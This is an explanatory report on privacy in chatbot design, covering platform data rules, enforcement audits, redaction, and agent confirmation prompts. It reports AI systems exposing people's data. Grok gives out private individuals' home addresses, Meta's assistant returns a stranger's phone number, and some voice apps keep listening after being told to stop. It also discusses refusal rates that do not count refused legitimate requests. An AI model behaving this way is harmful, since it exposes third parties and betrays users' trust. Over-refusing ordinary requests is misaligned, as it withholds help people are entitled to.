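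Customers will still type personal information that nobody asked for, so software should mask it before storage, for example by replacing a card number with a label. Mollaeefar and colleagues did this in their study of shared chats, using placeholders made with a hash, a function that always turns the same input into the same scrambled code. Researchers can then see that a number recurs without seeing the number itself. A plain hash protects short values such as phone numbers poorly, because an attacker could hash every possible number and compare the results. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this. Masking before storage doesn't remove the copy that the model has already received, so an operator that uses another company's model should mask the message before sending it if the task allows.

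The bot's software can warn users when a message seems to contain a password, or when they are about to create a public link to a chat, and let them decide whether to continue.

Retention limits reduce the harm from any later leak. Amazon's *Policy Requirements* for add-ons to Alexa+, its newer voice assistant, allow developers to keep data only as long as the service needs it and require them to state how long that is. OpenAI also requires developers to publish a retention timeline. Neither company specifies a number of days, so a developer could state a long period and still comply if it can justify the need.

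The last response applies to agents, which can enter data on other companies' websites. The agent should show the user what it is about to send and to whom, and wait for approval.

### Redesigning a bank bot

Suppose a customer asks a bank's bot to dispute a payment to a gym that kept charging after the customer cancelled. The table shows how a poorly designed bot might handle the request and how the responses above would change that.

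| Stage | Careless bot | Redesigned bot | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the customer | Asks for full name and date of birth | Uses the existing login | Do not ask |
| Finding the payment | Asks for the full card number | Asks for the last four digits, because the customer has two cards | Ask for less, say why |
| Extra security check | Asks for a national identity number | Opens the bank's own verification page | Move to a secure form |
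| Customer types the full card number anyway | Saves it in the transcript | Saves only the last four digits | Mask before storage |
| Customer offers a doctor's letter as the reason for cancelling | Accepts it | Points out that it reveals a diagnosis, and suggests the cancellation email | Warn before sending |
| Closing the case | Keeps the whole chat indefinitely | Keeps the dispute record for a stated period and deletes the rest | Limit retention |
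| Complaining to the gym | Fills in the gym's web form with everything it has | Shows the customer each field and waits for approval | Confirm before entering data elsewhere |

The redesigned bot asks one question instead of three, so it will probably be quicker for most customers as well as more private. It costs the bank more to build because it has to connect to the login system and the card records. A small business without customer accounts has no login to connect to, so it may have to ask for an order number instead.

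The doctor's letter is the hardest case because the bank might need it if the gym's contract allows early cancellation only on medical grounds. The bot would then be wrong to discourage the customer from sharing it, so it should warn the customer what the letter reveals and let them decide.

### What regulators have required

The Replika case shows why an operator has to decide what its questions are for before it writes them. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app, €5 million under the GDPR. The authority found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data and that its privacy notice was inadequate. Luka also had no age checks when the authority blocked the app in February 2023, although the company said minors could not use the service.

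Age checks conflict somewhat with the advice to ask for less personal information, since a bot can hardly check a user's age without learning something about them. An operator can limit this conflict by having a separate service do the check and report only whether the user is old enough.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and xAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. Among other things, it asked how they use or share personal information from conversations, and how they test for and monitor harm. The commission issued these orders for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the commission had also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and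 privacy policies. Operators can't yet draw design rules from either inquiry, but those that have recorded what their bots ask for, and why, could answer such questions much more easily.

### What the platforms let a bot ask for

Platform rules are more specific than the law about which data a bot may request. Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy*, updated in September 2026, covers businesses that message customers on WhatsApp, and Meta's *Developer Policies* cover Messenger. Amazon's *Security Requirements for Alexa Skills* date from May 2024 and apply to the older kind of Alexa app. OpenAI's guidelines cover plugins, which it used to call ChatGPT apps.

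| Platform | Main prohibition | Other limits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Business | Asking for "full length" card numbers, account numbers, ID card numbers or other sensitive identifiers | No health data where the law demands stronger protection | User blocks and reports, automated and human review, restriction or removal |
| Messenger | Asking for "individual payment card, financial account numbers or other cardholder data" | No patient data from healthcare providers | Restriction, pausing or removal after "excessive negative feedback" |
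| Alexa skills | To "collect by voice or recite" passport, national identity, full account or full card numbers | Personal data only if the skill requires it, with notice and consent | Certification before release, rejection, suspension |
| Alexa+ add-ons | Collecting or reciting "private personal information via voice" | A permission prompt before first use, no input fields unrelated to the purpose | Certification before release, rejection |
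| ChatGPT plugins | To "collect, solicit, or process" payment card data, protected health information, government identifiers or passwords | No precise location, no full chat history | Review before listing, later removal |

WhatsApp's phrase "full length" seems to allow the redesigned bank bot to ask for the last four digits of a card. Messenger's rule lacks that phrase and adds "other cardholder data", so a cautious operator would avoid asking for even part of a card number there. But Messenger's rule omits identity numbers, so a delivery bot that asks for one would not break it, though it would break the specific prohibitions on the other platforms.

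Amazon and OpenAI forbid developers to collect more information than the service needs, which rules out asking for a date of birth unnecessarily. Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger policies instead list particular kinds of data, and neither list includes date of birth. Both policies still make the business responsible for following the law.

A ban can also block legitimate requests. A courier may need an identity number to clear a parcel through customs, but its WhatsApp bot can't ask for the full number, so the courier would have to use a secure form. WhatsApp's policy helps a little, because it requires businesses that automate their replies to offer another route, such as a human agent, a phone number or a web form. OpenAI similarly tells plugins not to request addresses and to send buyers to the seller's own site to pay, where a shop would presumably collect the delivery address.

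Amazon applies its strictest rules to financial add-ons for Alexa+. These must link to the customer's account through OAuth, require a four-digit PIN for sensitive functions, and confirm every transaction both by voice and in writing. Amazon rejects any that collect personally identifiable information during the conversation. The bank bot could meet these rules only if it relied on the linked account and did not ask for any card digits.

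### How well the rules are enforced

Amazon and OpenAI inspect a product before they list it. Under its *Policy Requirements for Alexa Skills*, Amazon may also close a developer's account for repeated or serious violations. Inspection before listing doesn't cover changes the developer makes afterwards. *Hey Alexa, Is This Skill Safe?*, a 2021 study of 90,194 skills, showed that a developer could alter a skill's code after approval to coax users into revealing information.

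Meta relies more on users to report problems. It approves the templates that businesses use to open WhatsApp conversations, but a business can reply freely within 24 hours of a customer's message, which is when a bot would ask most of its questions. Human and automated reviewers look at account details and at messages that users have reported. This review is weak protection against a sympathetic bot, because people in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues gave such a bot mostly truthful details and rarely suspected it.

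Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform Policy Violations* gives another reason for doubt. It lists 19 kinds of violation that Meta may notify a business of, from alcohol and weapons to scams, and none is for requesting personal identifiers. Meta says it may change the list, and it can also act under its general policy, but the list suggests that its structured enforcement is mainly about what businesses sell. Meta's *Messenger Platform and IG Messaging API policy* says that a business restricted for a violation on Messenger gets an explanation by email and can reply with questions.

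Outside audits are the best evidence of whether developers comply. SkillExplorer, the 2020 survey of voice apps by Guo and colleagues, found that 3.7% of the apps requested private information without following the rules. It also found 68 apps that kept listening to users' conversations after being told to stop. The apps were much simpler than today's chatbots, so the 3.7% rate is now mainly of historical interest.

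In the largest audit of chatbot apps, Wu and colleagues collected about 119,500 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT configured by outside developers, in May 2024. Only 4.6% of these contained Actions, which let a GPT send data to an outside service. Each Action has a description of the inputs it accepts. ChatGPT uses this description to fill in the inputs from the conversation, so an Action can collect details that users gave without being asked.

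The researchers sorted the inputs of 4,592 Actions into 145 types of data, such as email addresses and medical records. People labelled the first 1,000 descriptions and GPT-4o classified the rest, with an accuracy of about 92% in a check of 2,013 further descriptions. Half of the Actions collected at least five types of data, and a fifth collected at least ten.

About 500 of the roughly 5,500 GPTs with Actions (9.1%) collected passwords, access keys or other credentials, which OpenAI prohibited. These were 0.4% of all the GPTs in the sample. Most of them collected API keys, which give software access to a service, and only around 40 (0.7% of GPTs with Actions) collected passwords. A leaked key can be expensive, but its owner can cancel it, unlike an identity number.

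A recipe bot with two Actions is a clear example of unnecessary collection. One Action found recipes and received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. The other served advertisements and received the user's whole message, including health details. Reviewing the bot's questions would not reveal the problem, because the bot asked only about food.

Wu and colleagues also compared each Action's inputs with its privacy policy. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed everything they collected, although nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. The researchers counted general phrases such as "data about how you use our website" as vague, so some of the other Actions had disclosed their practices, but only loosely. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found that only 92 of the 109 outside domains that GPTs in its sample used had a privacy policy that the researchers could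 open. OpenAI required a link to a privacy policy but did not check what it led to.

OpenAI's current plugin rules address several of these faults. For instance, they ban advertisements and require task-specific inputs. No comparable audit of the plugins seems to exist, so it is unclear whether developers follow the new rules better than the old ones.

Two 2026 studies suggest that unnecessary or premature questions are still common enough to appear in small samples. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026) examined mental health apps, including companion bots. Of the 20 apps the researchers could use fully, 16 required an email address, and nine asked screening questions about mental health before the user had created an account. People therefore revealed symptoms before they could properly judge the service. All 25 apps whose code the researchers scanned contained at least one tracker, although this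 doesn't prove that the screening answers reached an advertiser.

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 models on legal problems drawn from 65 court cases in areas such as immigration and bankruptcy. The models sometimes asked for sensitive information that was not needed for legal advice. This suggests that general assistants, not only badly built apps, can ask intrusive questions. An immigrant who tells a chatbot about an expired visa, for example, has disclosed it to a technology company and may have gained nothing from doing so.

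### Requests about other people

OpenAI prohibits using ChatGPT agent to research or infer data that people strongly expect to remain private, whether or not the data is public. This rule resembles Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity.

In OpenAI's tests, the agent refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks. If that rate held for real requests, a person who made 50 attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. The rate also doesn't measure how often the agent refuses legitimate requests, such as those from a journalist checking a minister's office address or a tenant looking for a landlord's registered address. In all ten manual tests, the agent also refused to make decisions about matters such as housing, jobs or credit based on highly sensitive personal data.

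Chatbots have exposed people's personal information in two different ways. In June 2025, the Guardian reported that a man had asked Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp for a train company's helpline and received a stranger's mobile number, which was on the stranger's own website. In December 2025, Futurism reported that its staff had entered the names of 33 private individuals into Grok and got correct, current home addresses for ten of them. Neither report can show how often this happens in ordinary use.

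The two cases need different remedies. The man's request in the first case was legitimate, so refusing it would have been wrong. The assistant should have taken the number from the train company's own site or told him it couldn't find it. Grok should have declined the request it received, however accurate its sources were. It could still have offered help that doesn't reveal an address, such as drafting a message to send through a mutual friend.

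Platform rules cover third parties less thoroughly than customers. WhatsApp forbids businesses from giving one customer information from another customer's chat, which would apply to a leak like Lee Luda's. Amazon forbids Alexa skills from reciting public information about other people unless the skill's description names the source. Naming the source makes the skill more accountable but doesn't stop it from reading out an address.

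### Confirmation before an agent acts

An agent can reveal a user's data without anyone asking for it, for example by typing a home address into an optional field on a web form. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before it completes an action that affects the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email.

| Test of ChatGPT agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation before relevant actions in general | 91.0% |
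| Before changing permissions, for example on a shared document | 100% |
| Before sending high-stakes messages | 99.9% |
| Before completing financial transactions | 100% |
| Avoided sharing sensitive data by mistake | 8 of 8 tasks |

OpenAI says faults in the test made the 91% figure too low. The results are reassuring about money and permissions but weakest on the point that matters most for privacy, which was tested on eight tasks. Confirmation can also come too late, because some websites save what a visitor types before the visitor presses "submit". An agent that asks only at the last step may already have given the data away.

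OpenAI therefore added other protections at launch. When the agent is working in a sensitive place such as an email or bank account, it pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This makes the agent safer but less useful, because the user has to watch it. OpenAI also switched off the agent's memory of earlier chats so an attacker couldn't trick it into revealing them.

Many other developers ask for approval less consistently. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) examined programs that connect language models to outside tools through a common standard. Among those the researchers could classify, 77.2% let the user switch tools or connections on and off, but only 37.2% required the user's approval before each use of a tool.

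Asking for approval every time isn't necessarily best, because a user who has to approve 30 harmless searches will probably approve the next request without reading it, even if it contains a passport number. An operator could instead have the chatbot ask once for each new combination of recipient and type of data. The bank bot would then ask before giving the gym the customer's email address, and again before giving it the doctor's letter, but not each time it looked up the gym's opening hours.

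### Whether warnings and redaction work

Mollaeefar and colleagues recommend warnings during the chat and a scan before users share a link. In the long conversations they divided into quarters, most disclosures came in the last quarter, which suggests that a notice at the start isn't enough. But they did not test whether warnings change what users write.

False alarms could easily make people ignore the warnings. At the 8% rate that Mollaeefar and colleagues found, about 80 of every 1,000 chats that users are about to share would contain private data. A scanner that caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would give 64 correct warnings and 92 wrong ones. Errors on this scale are plausible, since their software agreed with human experts 77.5% of the time. A warning that highlights the exact words that triggered it would at least let the user dismiss a mistake quickly.

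Some evidence suggests that people will remove personal details when a tool makes it easy. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that finds personal information in a message and offers to delete it or make it vaguer before the user sends it. It helped the 12 volunteers who tried it share less unnecessary information. The sample was small and the volunteers knew they were testing a privacy tool, so this is weak evidence about the public. The study also can't show whether people would keep using the extension for months.

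The loss of usefulness from removing personal details depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025), Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li measured how much personal detail they could remove from messages without making the answers worse. They could redact 85.7% of it with GPT-5, but only 19.3% with a very small open model. A stronger model can apparently answer well despite the missing details. An operator that chooses a small model to keep data on its own computers may therefore have to give that model more personal detail.

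Averages like these also hide cases in which a detail is essential. A bot can improve a cover letter without the applicant's name or phone number, but it can't judge whether a medicine is safe for someone if software has removed their age and other prescriptions. Replacing a detail with a vaguer one often works better than deleting it. For example, "a woman in her seventies who takes blood thinners" identifies almost nobody but still gives the bot the relevant information.
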